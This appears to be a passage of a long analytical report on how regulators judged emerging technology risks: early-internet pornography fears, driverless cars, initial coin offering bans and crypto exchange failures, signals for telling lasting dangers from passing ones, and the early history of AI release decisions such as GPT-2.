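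Malta went furthest, passing three laws in the summer of 2018 to attract the industry. From November an issuer had to register a white paper, the document that describes a project to buyers, and appoint a licensed agent to check that it complied. By then Bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its peak value and the market was shrinking fast. Unlike Nevada, which legislated for driverless cars before they arrived, Malta acted when the boom was nearly over. A European Union regulation that took full effect at the end of 2024 has replaced most of the Maltese system and requires white papers for most public offerings across the EU.

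### How many offerings were frauds?

Many news articles from 2018 carried the claim that "80 percent of ICOs are scams", which came from Satis Group, a firm that advised companies on coin offerings. Bellavitis and colleagues report a much lower rate from academic research. Lars Hornuf and two co-authors examined 1,393 offerings from September 2016 to July 2018 and found 274 cases of fraud, or about 20 percent. They counted 188 suspected cases and 175 confirmed ones, which add up to more than 274, so some cases must have been suspected first and confirmed later. Confirmed frauds alone come to about 13 percent of the offerings.

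Satis counted a project as a scam, even if it had raised no money, if its promoters had invited people to invest without intending to do the work, or if people on message boards and websites considered it a scam. That definition includes many hastily made websites that hardly anyone paid. The projects in Hornuf's sample had left enough of a record to study, so they were probably more serious efforts, though some frauds among them may also have gone undetected.

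Satis estimated that only about 11 percent of the money went to scams, and three projects accounted for nearly all of that 11 percent. Without them, the share drops to 0.3 percent.

| Who counted | Share | What they counted | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornuf and co-authors | 20% | Suspected or confirmed fraud | 1,393 offerings |
| Satis Group | About 80% | No intention to deliver, or a reputation as a scam | Projects that invited investment |
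| Satis Group | 11% | The same | Money raised |
| People's Bank of China | Over 90% | Possible illegal fundraising or fraud | White papers it examined |

Even the 11 percent is doubtful. One of the three big scams was AriseBank, a Texas company that claimed to have raised $600 million. When its founder pleaded guilty in 2019, prosecutors put investors' losses at a little over $4 million, so the company's own exaggeration had inflated the fraud statistics. Another was Savedroid, a German company that seemed to vanish with $50 million in April 2018, until its founder reappeared and called the disappearance a publicity stunt.

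The Chinese figure comes from an unnamed source who spoke to Caixin, and it covers more than fraud. Raising money from the public without permission is illegal in China, so the 90 percent could include honest start-ups. The same source said that fewer than 1 percent of offerings had spent the money on real projects, which is more damning, but most of the offerings were only a few months old.

The share of offerings that were fraudulent matters to a regulator deciding whether to warn the public, because most of the listings a person could browse in 2018 were junk. A regulator deciding whether to ban the whole market needs to know what share of the money is at risk, and the evidence on that was much less alarming than the headlines. Investors could also lose money without fraud. Benedetti and Kostovetsky, two finance researchers, found that fewer than half of the start-ups were still active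 on Twitter four months after their sale ended.

### What happened elsewhere after the bans

Entrepreneurs can move a token sale to another country by registering a company there, so a national ban might just send the sales abroad. Two studies have tried to measure this effect.

Bellavitis and colleagues collected offerings from ICObench, a website where volunteer experts rated projects from 1 to 5, and counted them by country and quarter from mid-2015 to late 2019. They covered up to 108 countries, excluding China and South Korea. Their model includes the price of Bitcoin, online searches, news coverage and each country's wealth. It estimates the trend before the bans, a jump when they took effect, and the trend afterwards.

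The number of offerings elsewhere jumped by 83 percent and then fell by 21 percent a quarter. At those rates, it was below its level before the bans within three quarters (1.83 × 0.79³ ≈ 0.9). Low-rated offerings jumped by 133 percent and then fell by 45 percent a quarter, while the number of high-rated ones hardly changed. The white paper for one low-rated offering, the Nitro Platform Token from Malta, described making money with it as "Easier than Tetris", and the researchers couldn't trace the project's six team members online. As offerings like this disappeared, the average rating rose from about 2.55 at the time of the bans to 3.3 by late 2019. The researchers conclude that the bans caused a rush of poor projects and then cleaned up the market.

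The pattern is believable, but the study can't show that the bans caused it. The variable that represents them is 0 for every country before the third quarter of 2017 and 1 for every country from then on. With no unaffected countries for comparison, the variable also picks up anything else that changed worldwide at that time. The SEC published its report in the same quarter. Bitcoin climbed to nearly $20,000 in December 2017 and then crashed, which would drive out weak projects even without a ban. The model adjusts for Bitcoin's price, but that is a rough measure of a mania. The ratings also record what the website's reviewers thought of a project, not whether its buyers lost money.

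*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) compares the number of offerings per month across eight regions of the world from 2014 to 2021. After the SEC's report, Europe gained 13.88 offerings a month relative to the other regions.

This number comes from their summary figures. Europe had 2.6 offerings a month before July 2017 and 18.7 afterwards, a gain of 16.1. The other seven regions averaged 0.5 before and 2.7 afterwards, a gain of 2.2. The difference between the two gains is 13.9.

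This calculation assumes that without the SEC's report, Europe would have gained the same number of offerings as a typical region such as Oceania or Africa. But Europe already had 43 percent of the world's offerings, so a worldwide boom would have added many more there even if nobody had moved. Had Europe grown in proportion to the other regions, it would have reached about 14.1 offerings a month. Relocation might therefore explain between four and five offerings a month, about a third of the headline figure. Europe's share of all offerings rose from 43 to 50 percent. Sharma and colleagues report that the effect persists in models based on proportional growth, so it is probably real, but it is modest.

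They acknowledge that eight regions is a small sample, that a company's legal address may not be where it works, and that other events could explain the timing. Without Switzerland, Malta and four other popular locations, the estimate falls to 5.66. North America gained slightly on the other regions, whereas it should have fallen behind them if American issuers had left in large numbers. Because the two bans came within ten weeks of the SEC's report, neither study can separate the effects of the three events.

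The evidence from South Korea is more direct. In September 2018 its Financial Supervisory Service sent a questionnaire to 22 Korean companies that had held offerings abroad. Thirteen answered, and together they had raised 566.4 billion won, or $509 million, since the second half of 2017. That was 23 times what the fake-coin sellers of 2017 had taken. According to CoinDesk's *South Korea Will Maintain ICO Ban After Finding Token Projects Broke Rules*, firms had set up shell companies in Singapore to get around the ban, and some had still raised money from Koreans.

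The Block's *South Korea upholds domestic ICO ban citing high risks, rule violations* adds that the tokens had lost nearly 68 percent of their value on average. The regulator treated this as a reason to keep the ban, but Bitcoin fell by about 80 percent in the year after its December 2017 peak, so the loss shows little about these companies. The survey is better evidence that the ban had moved the companies' paperwork to Singapore while their customers remained in Korea.

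### Where the big losses came

The largest losses came in 2022, long after the boom in offerings had ended, and most of them hit people who had entrusted their money to a company.

TerraUSD was a token that its makers said would always be worth a dollar. Its value depended on traders being able to swap it for another token, Luna. Both collapsed in May 2022, and about $40 billion of market value disappeared in a week. Do Kwon, a South Korean, had founded the company behind them in Singapore in 2018, when South Korea's ban made it impractical to launch a token at home. By one widely reported estimate, about 280,000 South Koreans lost money. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States in 2025.

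Celsius started with a coin offering in 2018. It took deposits of cryptocurrency, promised interest of up to 18 percent and lent the deposits out. It froze withdrawals in June 2022 and went bankrupt the next month, owing its customers about $4.7 billion.

FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, and customers usually left their coins in their accounts there. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had secretly let his trading company, Alameda Research, use customers' money. Early in November 2022 a press report revealed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw, and on 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy with about $8 billion of their money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later. The bankruptcy managers have recovered enough to repay most customers in full at November 2022 prices, so the customers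 missed the large rise in prices that followed.

Companies that hold customers' coins can lose them, steal them or lend them out. Regulators had seen this danger before they had heard of coin offerings. Mt. Gox, an exchange in Tokyo, failed in early 2014 after thieves took coins then worth about $480 million. Bellavitis and colleagues counted $702 million in thefts from exchanges in the worst quarter they recorded. The danger persisted when offerings dwindled, because people still kept coins on exchanges.

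Some of the early rules did apply to exchanges, at least on paper. In 2017 the SEC warned that a website where people traded tokens that were securities had to register as an exchange. American brokers also have to keep customers' assets apart from their own. But the SEC didn't sue the largest exchanges, Binance and Coinbase, until June 2023. FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas, which had licensed it, and kept a smaller one for Americans.

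China's September 2017 order covered more than coin offerings, and the big Chinese exchanges stopped local trading within weeks. Even so, people in China had claims worth hundreds of millions of dollars when FTX failed.

South Korea was quick to ban coin offerings but had no law dedicated to protecting the coins people kept on exchanges. From March 2021 exchanges had to register under an anti-money-laundering law. Parliament passed an act to protect customers' assets on 30 June 2023, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Government to Ensure Virtual Asset User Protection, Transaction Transparency and Market Discipline* (2023). The act took effect in July 2024, nearly seven years after the ban.

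In response to the collapse of Mt. Gox, Japan had since April 2017 required exchanges to register and to hold customers' assets separately. When FTX collapsed, its Japanese subsidiary still had its customers' coins. Those customers could withdraw them from February 2023, while customers elsewhere waited for years. The rule dealt with a harm that had already occurred, and it imposed the same duty on exchanges whether or not a coin was a fraud, a security or a passing fashion.

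Securities rules and bans on offerings had some use against these failures. Terra, Celsius and FTX had all sold tokens, and a regulator who examined those sales closely might have found something wrong. But examining token sales would have been an indirect way to discover that an exchange was spending its customers' deposits.

### The rules of 2026

In March 2026 the SEC published an interpretation, far from its position of a few years earlier, under which most tokens are not securities in themselves. The Howey test still applies to how they are sold. A company that raises money by promising to build a network is selling an investment contract, but the contract can end once the company has kept its promises, and people can then trade the token like any other commodity.

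In August the SEC proposed a rule that would let issuers raise limited amounts without full registration. Paul Atkins, its chairman, had outlined the idea in March. Start-ups could raise about $5 million over four years, and larger issuers up to $75 million in any twelve months, if they published information about the project. The DAO's $150 million sale would have been twice the higher limit.

Congress hasn't put any of this into law. The CLARITY Act would divide responsibility for tokens between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates markets in goods such as wheat and oil. The House passed it in July 2025, but it failed in a Senate vote in 2026. The SEC's changes therefore depend largely on its own reading of a 1933 law, and a future commission could read it differently. That possibility is bad for companies that want certainty, but it makes mistakes easier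 to correct.

South Korea's proposal goes through parliament. *Draft Digital Asset Act Keeps to Original Plan After a Year of Debate* (Song, 2026) reports that on 24 November the Financial Services Commission published a draft law that would permit domestic offerings for the first time in nine years. An issuer would file a white paper with the commission describing the project, the risks, the number of tokens and how it would spend the money. The commission could demand corrections, and false statements could bring fines and criminal penalties. After publication, buyers would have seven days to think before the sale opened, according to *South Korea's FSC Unveils a Draft Digital Asset Act* (2026).

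The draft is stricter about the companies that hold people's coins. Exchanges would have to compensate customers for hacks and system failures even when they were not at fault. They would need separate licenses for trading, brokerage and custody, and no major shareholder could normally own more than 20 percent of an exchange. Exchange owners are furious about the ownership limit. In Sung (2026), *Government Draft Arrives After a Year's Delay*, a finance professor calls it the draft's most harmful clause because it would take control away from founders who built their companies legally.

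The law would take effect a year after parliament passed it and the government promulgated it, but no one knows when that will happen. China, by contrast, declared all cryptocurrency trading illegal in 2021 and hasn't lifted its ban on coin offerings.

### Does the reversal prove the bans wrong?

A government can drop a rule because it was a mistake, because circumstances have changed or because different people are in charge. South Korea's reversal seems to involve all three.

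Officials give the strongest evidence that the ban was a mistake. Yun (2026), in *Key Issues Left to Enforcement Decree*, reports that the draft is partly meant to end the practice of issuing coins through foundations set up abroad and then listing them on Korean exchanges. Regulators had known about this practice since their own survey in 2018. A ban gives people little protection if they can buy the same coins at home a few weeks later, and it leaves the regulator with less information about the seller. On this evidence, the ban was a poor way to protect Korean buyers by 2019 at the latest.

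That doesn't make the ban a poor decision in September 2017, when money was pouring in, most of the offerings were junk, and officials couldn't know that the market would shrink by itself within two years. A temporary halt while they wrote disclosure rules would have been easy to defend. The Korean government imposed the halt but then took nine years to write the rules. In 2022 the head of an investor-protection center at Upbit, South Korea's largest exchange, was already urging the government to provide white-paper templates, Forkast reported. Malta had required white papers in 2018.

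The market has changed too. An official quoted by Yun says Korean exchanges now have more than ten million accounts. The customer-protection law is in force, and regulators have a European system to copy. The draft would therefore allow offerings much more tightly controlled than those of 2017, so a person could consistently support both the earlier ban and the draft.

Politics had a lot to do with the timing. When he ran for president in 2022, Yoon Suk-yeol promised to allow coin offerings again, but Terra collapsed in the month he took office, and the ban outlasted his presidency. The rival party, now in government, had planned to pass a law by the end of 2025. Sung writes that some in the industry want parliament to act before January 2027, when an American law on stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a fixed value) takes effect.

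In the United States, the politics are harder to separate from money. Cryptocurrency companies were among the largest donors in the 2024 elections, and Donald Trump campaigned as their ally. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025. By March, World Liberty Financial, a company backed by the Trump family, had sold $550 million of its own tokens. This doesn't show that the new rules are bad, since a commission might have reached them on the merits. But the policy changed after an election, and no new evidence about how buyers fare had appeared to justify it.

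Comparing Korean savers' losses with those of savers in a similar country that allowed offerings would settle whether the bans worked. Neither of the two studies of offerings abroad made this comparison, but the Terra losses suggest that the difference may have been small.

South Korea's draft sets no limit on how much an individual can invest, so buyers' main protection is the white paper. Yet Bellavitis and colleagues describe most buyers in the last boom as speculators who did no research and resold their tokens before the product existed. The public system meant to host the white papers isn't ready, and officials said on 24 November that they would work out how to build it later.

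## Which signals separated lasting risks from passing ones

Each of the three technologies brought both a lasting danger and a passing fear. Long after the alarm of 1995, children could still find pornography online and strangers could still contact them, but pornography never came to dominate the internet. Drivers still stop paying attention in cars that need supervision, but the upheaval forecasters expected from driverless cars by 2021 hasn't arrived. Public sales of new tokens shrank within two years, but the larger losses came from companies that held customers' coins.

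A useful signal would have helped officials distinguish lasting risks from passing ones while they were writing the rules, in mid-1995 for the internet, from 2016 to 2018 for driverless cars and in September 2017 for coin offerings. Eight candidate signals are worth testing against that standard.

### Counting the harm

The most obvious signal is a reliable rate of harm, such as deaths per mile driven. Officials had no such rate in any of the three cases. In June 1995 senators could learn of ten or twelve prominent cases of adults luring children, but the number of children online was unknown. By March 2018 Uber's test cars had driven about 3 million miles, too few to tell an average driver from a terrible one. In September 2017 China's central bank knew how many people had bought tokens that year, but not how much they had lost.

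A good rate can also mislead when people apply it to new conditions. Waymo's low injury rate came from driving on ordinary streets, and it did not indicate that the company's cars would drive into closed freeway lanes in November 2026.

A statistic is more trustworthy once someone who wants to disprove it has tried. Rimm's 83.5 percent figure held up for only about two weeks after 26 June 1995, and some of the flaws were visible even earlier. Godwin saw from the abstract alone that most of the data came from 68 "adult" bulletin boards. He also noticed, as *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* recounts, that a study can't be the first of its kind and also show a trend. The government claimed in January 2017 that automatic steering had made Teslas safer, but an outside firm's check of that claim didn't come until 2019. With coin offerings, too, the checking came late, after the bans. *An Anatomy of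 Initial Coin Offerings* reports that using only the most reliable data overturned some conclusions of earlier studies.

Discrediting a false statistic can mislead people as badly as the statistic did, if they conclude that the risk isn't real. Rimm's number was wrong, but the danger to children was real, so a legislator who dropped the subject once the study was discredited would have made a mistake.

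### How the harm happens

A danger is easier to believe in when it has already harmed people in an older setting. By 1995 children had been calling paid telephone sex lines for more than a decade. The problem of bored supervisors had been known for longer. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a dial for rare jumps of the pointer missed more of them after the first half hour. Tesla gave its drivers, and Uber its test operators, roughly the same job. The danger of an exchange losing its customers' money was also familiar. American law had required futures brokers to keep customers' money separate since 1936, and the exchange Mt. Gox had lost its customers' coins in 2014. But fraud in the sale of investments was just as familiar, so in September 2017 the signal was equally strong for token sales, which soon shrank, and for exchanges, which kept failing.

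The swine flu scare of 1976 shows how badly a familiar mechanism can mislead. That January, soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to Hansen and Tickner, the outbreak fitted three theories about when epidemics return, and a new strain had never before appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government vaccinated 40 million people, but the virus didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

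The fourth signal is whether the harm grows with the number of people using a technology or with its price and the attention it gets. In mid-1995 the Web was growing fast, and simpler software was making all of it easier for children to reach. Pornography could become a smaller share of the internet as more ordinary users arrived, even while more children came across it. In 2016 driverless cars got most of the attention, but every car sold with Autopilot added another driver who might stop watching the road.

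Lasting risks were harder to tell from passing ones with coins. A token sale needs new buyers, most of whom come because prices are rising, while an exchange needs only people who own coins and leave them there. Allen, Fatás and Weder di Mauro (2022), in *Was the ICO Boom just a Sideshow of the Bitcoin and Ether*, tracked the prices of the largest tokens sold in 2017 and 2018. While Bitcoin and ether were climbing, the tokens' daily returns had correlations with them as low as 0.2 to 0.4, as if buyers were judging each project on its merits. After the crash the correlation rose as high as 0.8. So the evidence that tokens depended on the general boom became strong only after the boom was over. A better signal for a regulator in September 2017 was that the exchange Mt. Gox had failed before token sales took off, so they could not have caused its failure.

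This signal can be falsely reassuring. Exchanges tend to fail when falling prices make customers ask for their money back, as happened at FTX in November 2022. Someone watching the quiet market of 2019 might have concluded that exchanges were becoming less dangerous as excitement declined.

It also helps to ask whether a technology must work as promised for the harm to occur. A White House report of December 2016 estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. That harm required vehicles that could replace drivers, and nobody was selling one. Joshua Brown's death seven months earlier had required only a system that a driver would trust even though it still needed supervision. The question didn't help much with the early internet or coin offerings. Pornography reached children through software that already existed, and a token buyer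 could lose everything whether the project was a fraud, failed honestly or, like The DAO, had a flaw in its code.

The promised technology may also arrive late. An official who set the jobs question aside in 2018 would have been right for years, but states are now writing rules for driverless trucks.

### Who gains from the claim

Motive was a poor guide to which risks would last, though it is the signal people turn to most readily. Godwin argued that Rimm was using anti-pornography activists to win a national audience, while they were using him to manufacture evidence for regulation. Even if he was right, children could still reach pornography. The optimists about driverless cars in 2016 were mostly selling them and turned out to be wrong, but Gill Pratt, who told the public in January 2017 that the industry wasn't close, worked for Toyota. The figure that 80 percent of coin offerings were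 scams came in 2018 from a firm that advised issuers. Such a firm might want to play fraud down, or it might want its own clients to look honest by comparison.

The trouble with this signal is that someone can nearly always tell a story like this about somebody. Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited scientists and politicians in advance to deny that their products were dangerous, so a suspicious regulator would also have to discount such reassurances.

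### Moving away and undoing the damage

A blocked activity may simply move, as Uber's test cars did in December 2016 when they left California for Arizona. A website can move more easily than a car, since its owner can run it from another country and keep the same visitors. After China and South Korea banned coin offerings in September 2017, the number held elsewhere jumped. But Bellavitis and colleagues found no sign of an immediate rise in the amount of money raised, which suggests that investors didn't chase the extra offerings. Shrestha, Thewissen and colleagues (2019), in *Trust, regulation, and initial coin offerings*, studied 2,205 offerings from 105 countries and found more of them, raising more money, where institutions were stronger, so issuers weren't simply looking for the weakest government. Those countries probably also have more programmers and investors, so the result doesn't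 prove that regulation attracts issuers.

How easily an activity can move abroad helps a regulator judge whether a national rule is likely to work, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the danger will last. Token sales moved abroad easily and dwindled anyway, while drivers' habit of trusting half-automated cars persisted without moving anywhere.

The last signal is whether anyone can undo the harm. Nobody could undo what a stranger did to a child in 1995 or bring back Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Lost money can sometimes be returned. In July 2016 Ethereum's users reversed the theft from The DAO, and buyers got their ether back. That was not normal for cryptocurrency, though, and Mt. Gox's customers waited about ten years to get any of their coins.

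Irreversibility increases the harm a mistake would do, but it doesn't make the danger more likely to be real, as swine flu showed. It can still justify acting on a doubtful warning. Nesse (2018) applies the same reasoning to anxiety and vomiting in *The smoke detector principle*. These defenses often go off needlessly, but a false alarm does little harm compared with missing one real threat.

### What separated the dangers from the fears

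The table shows whether each signal would have distinguished lasting dangers from passing fears at the time officials were writing the rules.

| Signal | Internet content, 1995 | Driverless cars, 2016–18 | Coin offerings, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm counted against a sound denominator | No count existed | Too few miles | No count of losses |
| Count that survived hostile checking | Yes, the inflated figure soon failed | No, the check came in 2019 | No, the checks came later |
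| Mechanism known from older settings | Yes | Yes | No, both were familiar |
| Harm grows with use | Yes | Yes | Yes, but easy to miss |
| Who gains from the claim | No | Partly | No |
| Harm requires the technology to work as promised | No, neither did | Yes | No, neither did |
| Activity moves elsewhere when blocked | No | No | No |
| Harm can't be undone | No | No | No |

The most useful signal was whether a risk grew with use, followed by whether it had a known mechanism. A legislative aide could have checked both in a week, without a survey or a lawsuit, by asking whether people had been hurt this way before and whether more would be exposed once the excitement ended. The question about promised performance was useful in only one case, but it would have spared Congress a lot of work on the SELF DRIVE Act.

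The answers are matters of judgment, so interested parties can dispute them in a way they can't dispute a reliable crash rate. They also don't show how large a danger will be. A senator using them in 1995 could have predicted that strangers would go on approaching children online, but not whether to expect a dozen cases a year or hundreds of thousands of reports.

Defenders of a new technology usually ask for counts of the harm it has done, but in every case those counts were missing when the decision came. They are still a useful signal, but they take time to accumulate. A regulator who wants them in time also has to start recording early how much the technology is used, so that the harms can be expressed as a rate.

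### Larger collections of alarms

Three cases are very few, but researchers have judged larger numbers of health and environmental warnings in hindsight. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who re-examined 31 public controversies between 1948 and 1971. Edward Lawless had listed them in a 1977 book, and Mazur had a generation of further knowledge to draw on. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

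The amount of news coverage a warning received was unrelated to whether it was valid. Warnings that journalists or their sources had worked to publicize were as likely to be valid as those that got routine treatment. However, warnings that began as normal research at a recognized scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be right when they appeared alone than when the news was already full of other scares.

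Rimm's study could easily have passed the test of origin, since it carried Carnegie Mellon's name and appeared in a law journal. An official would still have had to ask whether any expert had reviewed it. The test can also reject a sound warning. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers had just lived through other scares.

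The larger collection, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), counted four false alarms among 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner later published the full list, and adding it up confirms the total.

| How the researchers classed the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Science still unsettled | 32 |
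| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The share of false alarms depends on how the 32 unsettled cases turn out. If all of them proved harmless, the false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 percent of the list. Counting only the real risks and the false alarms gives 4 in 32, or one in eight. The researchers relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national ones, and then on their own reading of the journals. Where official panels disagreed, the researchers generally did not call a case a false alarm unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

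Cox also objected to the cases classed as real risks. He criticized, for example, calling a risk real because a company had contaminated its own product. That complaint seems to fit the benzene in Perrier water, which led to a recall in 1990 although American officials saw no significant short-term danger. The researchers concede that others might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they are confident that genuine false alarms are few. Even on Cox's view, many entries, such as acid rain, the ozone layer and secondhand smoke, are plainly not false alarms.

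Mazur's 13 out of 31 were mistaken warnings, while Hansen's 4 out of 88 were government measures against dangers that didn't exist. These figures don't contradict each other, because officials ignored plenty of mistaken warnings, including the claims that coffee caused pancreatic cancer and that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine caused autism. They also aren't independent evidence, because Mazur's book was one of the main places where Hansen's team found its cases.

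The four false alarms also shared no warning sign that officials had missed. Southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, devastated the American corn crop in 1970, and the government told farmers to plant extra in 1971. The disease returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. Saccharin did cause bladder cancer in rats, but through a process that seems not to matter in humans. Food irradiation lost one of its approvals in 1968 after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Each fear had a known mechanism or measured harm behind it, so relying on the signals that worked best for the internet and driverless cars would have made the mistakes worse.

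Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch needless regulation quickly. That was true of the swine flu program, which ended within a year, but saccharin products in the United States carried a cancer warning from 1977 until 2000.

### Theories of technology panics

Some scholars think reactions to new technology follow the same pattern whatever the technology. If so, a regulator could recognize a panic by that pattern.

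*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) is the most careful account of how fears about new technologies recur. Amy Orben, a psychologist, begins with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and movie crime stories, and who compared them to alcoholics. Few people worry about radio drama now, but Orben finds nearly the same fears about comic books, television, video games and social media.

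She divides the cycle into four stages. Society becomes worried about a technology that is taking up more of children's time. Politicians then gain attention by opposing it and hand the search for an answer to scientists. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the previous technology, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether it harms all children in the same way. Before they reach better questions, people have moved on to a newer technology.

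In Orben's account, a panic in this cycle usually ends because a new technology distracts people, and seldom because evidence has settled the question. A fear's disappearance is therefore poor evidence that the danger was imaginary. Parents stopped worrying about radio before research had shown it to be harmless, and they might equally stop worrying about a harmful technology before research had shown it to be dangerous. Orben warns that technologies with serious harms will eventually arrive. She wants governments to make early decisions that are easy to correct, and then to monitor them.

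*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* draws a much more relaxed conclusion from a similar pattern. Grady and Castro wrote it in 2023 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization gets some of its money from technology companies. Their "tech panic cycle" also has four stages, called "trusting beginnings", "rising panic", "deflating fears" and "moving on". They blame the panics on elites, threatened industries, campaigners who need funding and newspapers that need readers. They advised holding off on new rules aimed at generative AI until the panic passed.

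In 1916 the British home secretary, Herbert Samuel, blamed films for much of the rise in juvenile crime. In 1932, when he was home secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

But all of the earlier panics they examine concern printed books, recorded sound and films, which don't physically injure people as cars do. A history that also covered leaded gasoline, asbestos and cars would include warnings that went through the first two stages and then came true. They also judge one of their own examples too quickly. They call musicians' fears of losing work to recordings unfounded because live music survived, but thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs within a few years of the arrival of sound in 1927.

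Grady and Castro concede that many past concerns were legitimate and that risks sometimes fell because society adapted. If people made a technology safer because they were worried about it, the calm that followed doesn't prove that the worry was needless. Their cycle may describe how newspapers and politicians behave, but an official in the middle of an alarm can't use it to tell whether the alarm is justified.

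### How far three cases can be trusted

The eight signals come from people who already knew how each case turned out. After FTX, the collapse of Mt. Gox is easy to recognize as a warning, but in 2017 it was one of many facts about cryptocurrency, and the boom in token sales was more exciting.

A signal could also get a perfect score by luck. Suppose each signal independently had an even chance of being right in any one case. A given signal would then be right in all three cases one time in eight. The chance that at least one of the eight signals gets a perfect score is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66 percent. Exactly one signal in the table has a perfect score, which is about what guessing would produce. The main reason to take growth with use seriously is that a harm that depends on use is unlikely to stop just because the publicity does.

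The choice of cases also distorts the result. All three have rules that aged badly, so they can't show which signals were present when a government got it right. All three also involved loud alarms or promises, so they reveal little about dangers that grow unnoticed. The division into lasting and passing risks may also prove wrong. Driverless trucks could still eliminate the jobs that people feared for in 2016, and South Korea's new law could revive coin offerings.

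A fairer test would fix the signals in advance and apply them to a list of technologies made before the outcomes were known, such as Lawless's list of controversies from 1948 to 1971. The scorers would also have to work without knowing how each case turned out, which is difficult with famous cases.

The harms in all three cases also fell on one child, one pedestrian or one group of customers at a time, so a government that guessed wrong could see the early victims and change its mind. The cases therefore offer almost no evidence about how well the signals would work for a danger whose first occurrence might be a catastrophe.

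## 2019 to 2024: the first warnings about advanced AI and the first rules

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in passable prose. Even on familiar topics, only about half its attempts were any good, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam.

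OpenAI first published a version of GPT-2 that was 8 percent of the full size, then larger ones in May and August 2019, and the whole model in November. By then, researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text written by different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version already online, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. Another group had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it couldn't know of every threat.

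OpenAI's caution is unlikely to be what prevented the misuse, because people could get similar models elsewhere. By August, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who was one of the replicators, complained in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model mainly slowed research on detecting fake text.

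Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, reviewed the episode five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He writes that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with milder effects than he had expected. The misuse spread once chatbots became easy for anyone to use. He thinks the most disruptive use was people churning out low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed. He also suspects that holding GPT-2 back provoked researchers into copying it. He roughly estimates that training a GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, so nobody could have kept it scarce for long.

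### What people remembered about GPT-2

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) describes a largely negative initial reaction from academics in the field, some of whom thought OpenAI only wanted media hype. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and wrote that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though OpenAI is often remembered as having said it.

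OpenAI later helped to spread the unflattering version, citing GPT-2 in March 2025 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left the company, called this a rewriting of history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and learned something at each one. He also worried that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

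In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* describes this as the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2. Critics quickly brought up the GPT-2 episode. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did so in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, when Anthropic later sold a version with added safeguards. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram compared such warnings to the boy who cried wolf, but noted that Anthropic was also selling shares.

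The comparison is weaker than it looks. In 2019 OpenAI had tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, but Clark concedes that it had run no experiments on most of the other misuses it named. Anthropic could point to flaws its model had found in widely used software, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes. GPT-2 is decent evidence that AI developers are bad at predicting when the harms they foresee will arrive, but it gives little reason to think the harms won't come.

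### The two statements of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. They feared widespread propaganda, job losses and eventually the loss of control over civilization. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it too, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

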